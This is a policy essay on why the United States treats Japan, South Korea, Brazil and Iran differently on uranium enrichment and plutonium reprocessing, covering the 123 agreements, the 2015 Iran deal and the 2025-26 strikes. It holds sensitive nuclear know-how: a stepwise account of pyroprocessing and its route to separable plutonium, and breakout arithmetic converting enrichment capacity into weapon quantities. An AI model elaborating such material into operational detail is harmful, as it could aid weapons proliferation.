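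There is still time to settle the details. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is running thirteen years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. But the prototype on land will need fuel before the submarine is finished. Any terms that Brazil and Australia agree to will also be hard to refuse to the next country that asks, and an analysis published by InDepthNews names Japan and South Korea as possible candidates.

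## Why has South Korea, an ally, been refused what Japan was allowed?

An alliance with the United States is evidently not enough to get its consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The United States has promised to defend South Korea with nuclear weapons, signed a defence treaty with it in 1953 and keeps troops there, but has withheld consent for both activities since the 1970s. Brazil kept its enrichment plant although the United States had never promised to defend it with nuclear weapons.

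South Korea does not yet have surplus nuclear capacity. Orta (2026), in *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*, notes that the country has 26 reactors and the world's fifth-largest nuclear industry, but no industrial enrichment plant, so it buys all its enriched uranium abroad. Other governments therefore have to judge a plant that South Korea hopes to build, without knowing how big it would be or who would govern the country by the time it opened.

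An enrichment plant that could meet just a tenth of South Korea's reactor demand could instead make about 39 significant quantities of weapons uranium a year. This estimate assumes that only 20 of the country's 26 reactors need fuel at the rate of a typical large reactor, about 105,000 SWU a year each, or 2.1 million SWU in total.

South Korea already has plutonium, but it is inside spent fuel. Its power stations held about 19,110 tonnes of this fuel in 2024, according to a government figure that Orta cites. Spent fuel usually contains between 0.4 and 1 per cent plutonium, depending on the reactor, so South Korea's would contain 76 to 191 tonnes. Japan has about 213 tonnes of plutonium on its territory, including what is still in spent fuel. The two countries' totals may not be very different, but Japan has extracted some of its plutonium and South Korea hasn't.

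### How pyroprocessing works

South Korea's nuclear scientists want to treat the spent fuel by pyroprocessing, an experimental method that uses molten salt and electric current. Conventional reprocessing uses acid instead. Pyroprocessing goes roughly like this:

1. Operators working by remote control chop up the fuel and heat it, which drives off radioactive gases and breaks the pellets into powder.
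2. They put the powder into molten lithium chloride at about 650 °C. A current strips the oxygen from the uranium and plutonium oxides and leaves metal. This is electroreduction. Much of the caesium and strontium, which give spent fuel most of its heat and radiation for the first few centuries, stays behind in the salt.
3. The metal goes into a second salt bath at about 500 °C, where a current carries the uranium across and deposits it, nearly pure, on a solid electrode.
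4. Operators then switch to an electrode of liquid cadmium. Plutonium collects there along with americium, curium, neptunium and leftover uranium, because in cadmium these metals deposit at similar voltages.
5. They boil off the cadmium and cast the mixed metal into fuel for a fast reactor.

Supporters call pyroprocessing proliferation-resistant because the plutonium stays mixed with other elements, including americium and curium. These give off heat and radiation, which makes the mixture unpleasant to handle and a poor material for a bomb. *Beyond the Politics of the U.S.–South Korea 123 Agreement* (Kim, 2014) reports that Seoul went further and argued that pyroprocessing isn't reprocessing at all. The classification mattered because US nuclear cooperation agreements require a partner to get US consent before reprocessing material covered by the agreement.

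The United States and South Korea began joint research on pyroprocessing in the early 2000s, building on American work from the 1990s. Officials in the George W. Bush administration later became worried and paused the cooperation, and the Department of Energy decided that pyroprocessing counted as reprocessing. According to Kim and Hibbs, the reason was that modifications to the technology could readily yield weapons-grade plutonium. No chemical process can turn reactor-grade plutonium into weapons-grade, so the realistic danger is that operators would get plutonium clean enough to use in a weapon. The Obama administration repeated the decision to Seoul when talks on a new agreement began in 2010.

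The decision was fair. The radioactive mixture would be a serious obstacle to a thief, but a government with a pyroprocessing plant already has the shielded rooms and remote handling equipment it needs to separate the plutonium. The mixture is also much less radioactive than the spent fuel it came from, and a small conventional plant could do the separation. Inspectors would also be less sure how much plutonium entered a pyroprocessing plant. In a conventional plant they can sample the fuel once it has dissolved into a uniform liquid, but pyroprocessing has no such stage.

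### The 1970s weapons programme

South Korea once tried to get plutonium for a bomb. President Park Chung-hee feared North Korea and the loss of American protection. The United States had withdrawn about 20,000 troops in 1971 and seemed likely to withdraw more. Orta writes that Park explored ways of developing nuclear weapons and that his government approached foreign suppliers for sensitive technology. The most important item it sought was a reprocessing plant from France.

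The United States stopped this by making it clear that loans and technical help for South Korea's power reactors were at risk, as was the wider relationship. South Korea needed these more than the French plant. It joined the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the plant in January 1976.

Orta also presents the 1974 nuclear cooperation agreement as a result of American pressure. That is probably too simple, since *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* (Davenport, 2025) dates the signing to 1972, before the argument over the French plant. In Davenport's account, South Korea agreed then to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. But the agreement would have had little force if South Korea hadn't depended on American reactors, fuel and credit.

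The alliance played two parts here. Doubts about it gave Park a reason to want the bomb, and dependence on it made him stop.

### The 2015 agreement

The 1974 agreement was due to expire in March 2014. Negotiations on a successor began in October 2010 and went so slowly that the two governments had to extend the old agreement by two years. South Korea wanted the kind of advance consent Japan had received in the 1980s. Robert Einhorn, the chief American negotiator for much of this time, later described Washington's answer as "not now" rather than "no, never".

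Kim argues that American officials thought they were settling a technical question with consequences for other countries, while South Koreans saw a test of trust. South Koreans resented that Washington had accepted reprocessing in Japan and in India, which never joined the NPT. Some supporters of South Korea's right to enrich would have been satisfied if the United States had acknowledged that right and trusted the country not to use it.

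The new agreement, which took effect on 25 November 2015, restricts what South Korea can do with material and technology from the United States. But it doesn't ban enrichment or reprocessing outright, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*. The table compares it with Japan's agreement.

| | Japan, agreement of 1987 | South Korea, agreement of 2015 |
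|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing at home | Advance consent | No consent, but a joint commission can consider it |
| Pyroprocessing | Falls under reprocessing | Research on electroreduction, the first electrical stage |
| Enrichment | Advance consent | Up to 20 per cent uranium-235, if both governments agree on an option |
| Reprocessing in Europe | Plutonium comes back as reactor fuel | Possible, but the fuel can return only with US consent |
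| Duration | Continues unless one side wants to change it | To 2035, with a possible five-year extension |

The commission was supposed to be South Korea's route to permission. It met in April 2016, January 2017 and August 2018, and then the regular meetings stopped. Orta attributes much of the loss of momentum to diplomats spending their time on a dispute between two companies instead. Westinghouse, the American reactor builder, accused Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, South Korea's state-owned reactor operator, of using Westinghouse's intellectual property.

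The other route was a ten-year joint study of spent fuel, launched in 2011 to establish whether pyroprocessing was technically feasible, economic and acceptable on non-proliferation grounds. In 2021 South Korea's science ministry reported that the results on feasibility were largely inconclusive and that more research was needed. South Koreans have reason to complain about the commission, which barely functioned, but less reason to complain about the study. Ten years of joint research had not shown that pyroprocessing was feasible, so South Korea had a weak basis for asking the United States to drop its objections.

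### Do Washington's reasons hold up?

Kim and Hibbs report that American policy accepted enrichment and reprocessing only in nuclear-weapon states and in countries that already had the technology and a good record. In their account, Washington didn't expect South Korea to build a bomb, but it worried that other countries would ask for the same thing and be harder to refuse.

South Korea's own behaviour suggests the worry was justified. For years its negotiators cited the consent given to Japan, and its commentators added India and then Iran. They now have a better example in the nuclear agreement the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026, which reportedly leaves out the usual ban on enrichment. Connery (2026), in *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, writes that the agreement could lead to an American-run enrichment plant on Saudi soil, or a "black box" whose workings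 the Saudis couldn't see. Saudi Arabia has no commercial reactors and has resisted stronger safeguards, while South Korea has applied the Additional Protocol since 2004.

The Saudi agreement may not survive, because a day after the signing President Trump made it conditional on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, according to The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026). Even so, Washington can't easily cite a general rule to refuse Seoul while it negotiates an exception for a country with a weaker case. The argument about precedent was good in 2015, when the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan had both renounced enrichment and reprocessing in their agreements. It is much weaker now, mostly because of the United States' own actions.

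The claim that Washington trusted Seoul is harder to accept. Kim and Hibbs attribute that trust to the American commitment to defend South Korea, so the trust should shrink if South Koreans stop believing in the commitment. Connery describes several reasons why they might. The United States moved missile defences from Asia to the Middle East during its 2026 war with Iran. In June a joint statement on nuclear planning omitted an earlier warning that a North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime.

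Some Americans have also shown distrust more openly than officials did in 2015. In December 2024 the US Department of Energy listed South Korea as a "sensitive country", a label that Davenport says is for states that pose a proliferation risk. South Korean officials blamed the listing on security problems at American laboratories, so it may be weaker evidence of distrust than it seems. In January 2026 four Democratic senators wrote to Trump objecting to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing, because the plants could supply material for weapons.

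Officials also cited North Korea. In a 1992 joint declaration, the two Koreas promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants. American negotiators feared that a plant in the South would end the declaration, and they wanted to be able to hold the North to it if talks resumed. The North has repeatedly broken the promise and now has a nuclear arsenal, so the South's restraint no longer achieves much. If negotiations do resume, it would help Seoul and Washington demand that the North give up its plants.

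A more convincing version of this argument is that a country bordering North Korea has an unusually strong motive to want its own bomb. Japan is within range of the same missiles, but it doesn't face a North Korean army across a land border. If American officials meant this, they were worried about South Korea's intentions as well as precedent.

Another possible reason is that Japan started earlier. It had a finished reprocessing plant in 1977 and South Korea didn't, though both countries had gone to France for the technology. South Korea dropped its plant under American pressure in January 1976, and the following year the Carter administration agreed to let Japan run its own. Japan's head start was therefore partly the result of American decisions. Treating the two countries differently was defensible at the time, because President Park Chung-hee had been seeking a bomb for South Korea,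 while Japan's leaders had studied the idea and decided against it. But refusing South Korea fifty years later because Japan started first mainly rewards Japan for building its plant before the rules tightened.

Japan also had a cleaner record, since South Korea disclosed in 2004 that it had conducted undeclared nuclear experiments. But South Korea could offer to accept the same wider controls as Japan, which would test whether the remaining objection is about safeguards or about the technology itself.

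### The promise of 2025

Trump met President Lee Jae Myung in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 29 October 2025. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), published two weeks later, states that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. Trump also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines.

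This reversed a policy that every administration since Gerald Ford's had followed, but it was not consent. The support had to be consistent with the 2015 agreement and with American law, and the two governments didn't specify a plant, a date or an amount. Connery suspects the text's publication was delayed because the governments had trouble agreeing on the details. Some South Koreans thought they had won a full endorsement until they saw the conditions.

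South Korea's nuclear record can't explain the change. The fuel study had been inconclusive, the commission had stopped meeting, and interest in a South Korean bomb had become more open since 2015. The obvious difference was Seoul's promise, at the same summit, to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding, in return for lower tariffs. American reactor builders also need South Korean suppliers. In October 2026, a US official called South Korean firms' involvement in America's nuclear expansion "almost mandatory" (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

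South Korea and the United States opened formal talks in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026. They could replace the 2015 agreement, amend part of it, or keep it unchanged and write new rules for carrying it out. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that the South Koreans were open to any of these. The State Department promised "tangible outcomes" as quickly as possible, with milestones through the year, and officials hoped to meet again in July.

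By mid-July the working-level talks were going far more slowly than expected, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim. In September the separate investment deal stalled as well. *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나* (김, 2026) reports that one obstacle was a pyroprocessing project that American negotiators wanted to fund with South Korean investment. Washington was therefore seeking South Korean money for a technology it had spent two decades discouraging South Korea from using. In late October the nuclear talks were still struggling, partly because of a dispute over the US-based online retailer Coupang. The American official would say only that enrichment and reprocessing needed further discussion.

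In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which Newspim expects to make South Korea's task harder. A new cooperation agreement must be before Congress for ninety days, and it takes effect unless Congress votes to block it. The president could veto that decision, so opponents would need two-thirds of each house to stop an agreement. They could still hold hearings, make the agreement politically damaging for the administration, and lead it to question whether the agreement is worth pursuing.

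### Weapons talk and the civilian case

Yoon Suk Yeol, President Lee's predecessor, suggested while in office that South Korea might need its own nuclear weapons to deter the North. President Lee isn't calling for them, but Davenport says the debate is still active. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, warned in June 2026 that many South Koreans saying they want the bomb complicates the negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Kang was talking about submarines, but the difficulty is at least as great for enrichment.

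These calls aren't strong evidence that Lee's government has a weapons plan, since some politicians in a democracy with a nuclear-armed enemy next door would make them anyway. They matter more as evidence about later governments. An enrichment plant could run for decades, so Washington would also be giving its consent to Lee's successors, and a single election has already replaced a president who raised the idea of a bomb with one who doesn't.

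South Korea already has several of the five ingredients that Levite and Dalton list for a threshold state, including capable armed forces and, according to Davenport, missiles powerful enough to carry a warhead. An enrichment or reprocessing plant would supply the fissile material.

South Korea's submarine plan makes its civilian case for enrichment harder to separate from a military one. Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* (2026) described South Korea as seeking wider enrichment and reprocessing rights to support the plan. The 2015 agreement forbids any military use of the material it covers, so naval fuel would need a separate agreement. Seoul has proposed a law against using the fuel in weapons. It also says it wants to buy the fuel from the United States and keep it below 20 per cent uranium-235. If it does, it doesn't need an enrichment plant for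 the submarines, and its diplomats would do better to discuss the two separately.

Supporters of enrichment reply mainly that it would make South Korea's fuel supply more secure. Orta cites customs data in which 45 per cent of the country's enriched uranium imports in 2024 came from Russia. The data are rough, since they also list Canada and Australia, which don't enrich uranium commercially, but South Korea does depend on Russia, and that is politically awkward. Connery adds that South Korea imports about 94 per cent of its energy, and that the war with Iran disrupted the oil and gas it buys from the Middle East.

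The oil shock is a good argument for building more reactors, but it doesn't show that South Korea should enrich its own uranium. Enriched uranium doesn't come through the Strait of Hormuz, and a country can store several years' supply in a fairly small building. South Korea has also found other suppliers. In February 2025 its reactor operator signed a ten-year contract with Centrus, an American enrichment company, and it may invest in the company's plant in Ohio. South Korea has already built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates and won a contract in the Czech Republic without a domestic enrichment plant, though supporters say that having one would help it sell reactors because it could offer fuel with them, and it might.

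The waste problem is more urgent. The spent fuel pools at the Kori and Hanbit power stations will be full by the early 2030s, and South Korea's nuclear waste law sets targets of 2050 for an interim store and 2060 for a permanent one. Pyroprocessing could reduce the volume of the most troublesome waste, but almost certainly not at industrial scale before the pools fill up, and some waste would still need burying. Dry casks, which hold older spent fuel in steel and concrete above ground, are available much sooner. South Korean and American companies are designing a system they hope regulators will approve by 2027.

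Pyroprocessing also depends on fast reactors to burn the metal it produces, as Japan's original plutonium plans did. If South Korea built its plant before the reactors were ready, it would accumulate plutonium mixed with other metals and have nowhere to use it.

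## Why was Iran's capacity taken as a sign of weapons intent?

Before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's measure. Japan has enough plutonium on its own soil for more than a hundred times as many, so the size of the stock can't explain why Iran faced sanctions and air strikes while Japan kept US permission to reprocess spent fuel.

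Iran's surplus looked worse mainly because Iran had almost no civilian use for the uranium it enriched. Outsiders also had evidence that Iran had once worked on a bomb, but that evidence came from documents and uranium traces, not from the surplus. People arguing about Iran often don't separate these two reasons for suspicion.

### Natanz had no reactor to fuel

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities, including one at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and found a pilot enrichment plant beside underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges.

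Iran had one power reactor under construction, at Bushehr on the Gulf. Russia was building it and expected to supply the fuel. Iran's first-generation centrifuges have managed roughly 0.9 SWU a year each, so the full plant would have produced:

50,000 × 0.9 = 45,000 SWU a year

Natanz's planned output was about 43 per cent of what a large reactor needs, or enough for eight significant quantities a year. Even if the machines had worked twice as well, they would barely have fuelled one reactor. So the plant wasn't too big for a civilian programme, and it would have produced a little less than Brazil's plant does today. The problem was that the only reactor it could have served already had a supplier, and Iran would also have needed Russian design data to make fuel that fitted.

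Iran replied that it planned many more reactors and that foreign suppliers had let it down before, including on contracts signed under the Shah. Delays at Bushehr give the complaint about suppliers some support. In late 2007 the reactor's first fuel was sealed and ready in Russia but had no shipping date. World Nuclear News' *Iranian weapons programme halted since 2003* quotes a spokesman for President Vladimir Putin as saying that the sooner Russia shipped it, the less Iran would need its own enrichment. Putin blamed technical problems for the delays, but an Iranian official could reasonably have suspected that Moscow was using the fuel as leverage. Even so, stockpiling fuel is much cheaper than building an enrichment plant, and Bushehr didn't produce electricity until 2011.

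Iran may not have breached its safeguards agreement by building Natanz in secret, because the rules it then followed required it to declare a plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But inspectors soon found that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without declaring it, and had used some undeclared uranium to test centrifuges. Unlike Brazil, which hid its programme before it accepted full safeguards, Iran hid material it had already promised to declare. This was a good reason to distrust Iran's later declarations, and would have been even if Natanz had been the right size to supply a reactor that needed its fuel.

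### Weapons work before 2004

In 2004 the United States obtained documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on high explosives and on fitting a warhead to a missile. The IAEA investigated for more than a decade and concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some of the work had continued afterwards. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. It also found that the effort hadn't gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some skills. The agency's board then closed the investigation.

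More evidence came in 2018, when Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents described a plan for five warheads. Inspectors then found uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared as nuclear. Western officials think the traces may come from the same programme, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations because it hadn't cooperated with the investigation into the traces, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

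Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told the board that its 2015 resolution had conclusively settled all past issues (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). This claim is hard to accept for uranium that inspectors detected after the resolution. If the traces came from undeclared material, the IAEA still needs to know where the rest of that material went.

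Iran's weapons work is far stronger evidence of intent than its centrifuges are. Many countries have wanted centrifuges to make fuel, but it's hard to think of a civilian reason to design a warhead. However, the weapons work is evidence of Iran's intent before 2004. How much it should count in 2025 depends on whether Iran gave up the goal of building a weapon or only stopped working on it.

### American intelligence on Iran's intentions

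In 2005, American analysts judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, but in 2007 they wrote that they did not know whether it currently intended to do so (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

The 2007 estimate, reproduced in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*, also judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design work and covert conversion and enrichment. This excluded Iran's declared enrichment, so the finding didn't imply that Natanz was harmless. The analysts thought Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open, which made it a hedger in Levite and Dalton's terms.

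They kept roughly that position for the next eighteen years, while the surplus grew enormously. As of 26 September 2024, they still assessed that Iran was not building a weapon, though it had done things that left it better placed to build one (USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*). In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also warned that a decades-old Iranian taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was eroding, and that this had probably encouraged Iranians who wanted a weapon (Jewish Insider's *Gabbard*, 2025).

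That June, President Trump said "She's wrong" about Gabbard's assessment (Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026)). He may have known something she hadn't told the Senate, but no published intelligence shows that Iran had decided to build a bomb. American agencies, which have far more access to secrets than most observers, read the surplus as a sign that Iran wanted the option of building one.

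### A plant that was too small for fuel

Fordow is the best example of capacity that was suspicious in itself. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building this enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it knew that others had discovered it.

The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which would provide 2,700 SWU a year at the same rate per centrifuge as before. It would have taken nearly forty years to produce one year's fuel for Bushehr. But if Iran had fed it with uranium already enriched to 4 per cent, it could have produced enough material for about three weapons every two years.

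Iran said it wanted a backup in case Natanz was bombed, a fear that proved well founded. A backup that small couldn't have produced enough fuel to run a reactor, although it would have helped some engineers maintain their skills. Its size and secrecy together fit a weapons option better than a fuel supply, and would have done so whichever country had built it.

### The 2015 deal

Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed in November 2013 that any final deal would allow Iran enrichment consistent with its "practical needs", but they disagreed widely about what those needs were. In July 2014 Khamenei put Iran's eventual need at 190,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, nearly enough for two large reactors. Western governments thought the current need was close to nothing, since Russia was fuelling the Bushehr reactor.

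The July 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, which could do about 4,550 SWU a year, or about 4 per cent of what the Bushehr reactor uses. American negotiators set the limit mainly so that Iran would take at least a year to produce enough uranium for a weapon, rather than from an estimate of how much enrichment it needed. Starting from its permitted stock of low-enriched uranium, Iran would have needed about 4,400 SWU to produce one significant quantity, which is just under a year's work for those centrifuges.

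| | Limit under the 2015 deal | Iran in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 3.67 per cent, for 15 years | Up to 60 per cent |
| Enriched uranium | About 203 kg, for 15 years | More than 9,000 kg |
| Centrifuges enriching | 5,060 first-generation machines, for 10 years | Several times as many, including faster models |
| Fordow | No enrichment, for 15 years | Enriching to 60 per cent |
| Additional Protocol | Applied, pending ratification | Not applied since February 2021 |

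Inspectors also got powers that no other country had accepted. They could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts for 20 years and track uranium from the mines and mills for 25. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the dispute had to be settled within 24 days. These powers were a way to deal with the danger, also present in Brazil, that a state might build centrifuges for a secret plant.

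Iran shipped out about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, nearly all its stock, and removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges. In return the Security Council suspended its sanctions. Critics objected that the main limits would expire, after which Iran could lawfully build an industrial enrichment programme. They had a point, because a state willing to wait could have kept every promise and ended up much closer to a bomb. But for at least ten years the surplus would have been small, and inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing if it grew.

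### After the United States left

Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. The IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. Iran stayed within them for about another year, while European governments tried and largely failed to preserve the trade it had been promised. Then it began to break them in stages:

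- In July 2019 it passed the limits on its stock and on enrichment above 3.67 per cent.
- In January 2021 it started enriching to 20 per cent, weeks after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led the earlier weapons work.
- In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.
- In April 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

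Iran called these steps reversible and offered to undo them if the United States returned to the nuclear deal, but talks on that failed in 2022. Some of the gains couldn't be undone anyway, because Iran's engineers would still know how to run faster centrifuges.

### What 440.9 kg of uranium amounts to

The IAEA's figure for June 2025 refers to uranium in which up to 60 per cent is uranium-235. Taking all of it at 60 per cent:

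440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 / 25 = 10.6 significant quantities

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, also estimated that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was enough for up to ten bombs, and added that this didn't mean Iran had one (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). Enriching the whole stockpile to 90 per cent would take only about 1,350 separative work units (SWU). A plant with the capacity of Brazil's could do that in eight to ten days, ignoring the time needed to rearrange the cascades. Iran would then have had to turn the uranium gas into metal and build the rest of the weapon.

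Both the 25 kg benchmark and the assumption that Iran could use every kilogram are debatable. If critics of the IAEA are right that a weapon could need only 3 kg of uranium-235, the same stock would be enough for 88 weapons. Adding Iran's less enriched uranium raises the total. An American intelligence report from late 2024, described by VOA, estimated that the whole stockpile far exceeded civilian needs and could yield more than a dozen weapons if Iran enriched it further.

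Iran's main civilian explanation for the 60 per cent uranium was medical isotopes, though it has also talked about nuclear-powered ships, which it doesn't have. The medical explanation had some basis, because some producers have used highly enriched uranium to make molybdenum-99, which hospitals rely on for scans. But most have switched to uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, and even before the switch, producers worldwide used only about 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Iran turned roughly 2 kg of its 60 per cent uranium into targets for its research reactor and left nearly all the rest as gas, ready to go back into centrifuges.

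So civilian use does not explain Iran's enriched uranium, a claim no one can make as strongly about Japan's plutonium or Brazil's plant. According to Grossi, quoted by Levite and Dalton, no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching to such levels. In February 2024, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, came close to admitting what the stock was for. He compared a bomb to a car and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, but that each part served its own purpose.

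Iran may still have been preparing to build a weapon, or it may have wanted everyone to know that it could, to strengthen its bargaining position. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent fits both explanations. Staying at 60 per cent for four years, while inspectors measured the stock, fits bargaining better, because a government that had already decided to build a weapon would have had less reason to wait or to allow the measurements. According to the assessment in the 2024 intelligence report, Iranian leaders knew their capacity made threats to build a weapon more credible.

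The difference may not have mattered much to Israel. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* traces Israeli policy to the memory of the Holocaust and to the doctrine of Prime Minister Menachem Begin, under whom Israel's air force destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. These lead Israelis to see any regional nuclear programme "in the darkest possible light" and to make large sacrifices to stop it. If Iran could finish enriching uranium in days, Israel would have had almost no time to find out that Iran had changed its mind and decided to build a weapon, so it had a reason to act even if the probability of that was low.

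### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on the morning of 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day and they never went. On 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency a few days later.

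Inspectors returned for a while but never got into the bombed facilities. By November 2025 they had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit, according to the IAEA (2025).

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei and other senior officials. This time they mostly hit military targets. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025, while Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says some were hit in the new war. Both could be true if the damage was minor.

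American intelligence gave little support to the nuclear case for the second war. In written testimony that March, Gabbard said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes (Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026)). She left that sentence out when she spoke to senators, and told them that Iran had been trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure (Gabbard's *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026)). The statements could both be true if Iran was clearing rubble and repairing buildings, but the spoken one sounds much more alarming.

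A June 2026 memorandum between Washington and Tehran required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and would have waived sanctions without ending them permanently (Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). Talks on carrying it out have stalled. In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium wouldn't go to another country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Ten days later the foreign minister was open to a deal that kept the stock in Iran and matched Iran's needs (El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026)). The two sides are therefore arguing again about what Iran needs, as they were in 2014.

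Nobody outside Iran can say where the 440.9 kg is. The IAEA should normally check such material every month, but it hasn't done so since the June 2025 attacks. Visiting wouldn't be enough to reconstruct the missing period, because the continuous record from seals, cameras and measurements was interrupted. The agency also doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets in 2025.

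In its November 2026 report, the agency wrote that it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, which is weaker than finding that it had. Some or all of the uranium may be under rubble. But 42 kg of it is enough for one weapon once enriched to 90 per cent, so it would matter if even a small fraction were missing.

### Iran's case for refusing access

The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Najafi told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that the IAEA saw no technical or safety reason to stay away (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).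 They also said that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. After the vote, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

When the argument resumed on 19 November, the four powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Najafi answered that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring meant blaming the victim, according to the summary in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

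Iran's best argument is that it has no solid guarantee the United States wouldn't use inspectors' findings to choose targets. The United States sits on the IAEA's board, has threatened further attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, and is offering up to $20 million for information about the programme. The IAEA's confidential report on Iran reached the Associated Press and Reuters on the day member states received it, which is unlikely to have reassured Iran. Any state in this position would want to hide its most valuable uranium, whether it planned to build a bomb, trade the uranium away or just keep it.

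The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Iran is building a weapon now, but better evidence that it wants to keep the option, since it could have removed much of the danger by diluting the stock under supervision. Fear of an attack also can't explain why, for years before June 2025, Iran failed to account for the old uranium traces. A government that refuses to provide any information can't expect others to believe what it says about the parts of its program they can't see.

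Iran also has a legal case, because the NPT affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and doesn't cap enrichment. But the treaty also requires inspections, and in September 2025 the Security Council reinstated six resolutions that order Iran to stop enriching altogether. Iran says the reinstatement was invalid. Najafi described part of the Western position as a demand for "zero enrichment". No other NPT member is under a Council order to stop enriching except North Korea, whose claim to have left the treaty is disputed.

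Iranian officials have long compared their country's nuclear program to those of Japan and Brazil, and the comparison is partly valid. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, while Brazil has never applied it. Japan has far more weapons-usable material than Iran. Japan and Brazil both kept their plants, whereas the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were confirming that Iran was complying with it.

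Iran differs from Brazil and Japan in what it did with its capacity. Brazil enriches to about 5 per cent for reactors that need more fuel than it can make. Japan publishes its holdings by the kilogram and has no known warhead design. Neither has hidden declarable nuclear material on anything like Iran's scale. A government that applied the same test of purpose, past breaches and openness to all three would still rate Iran worst.

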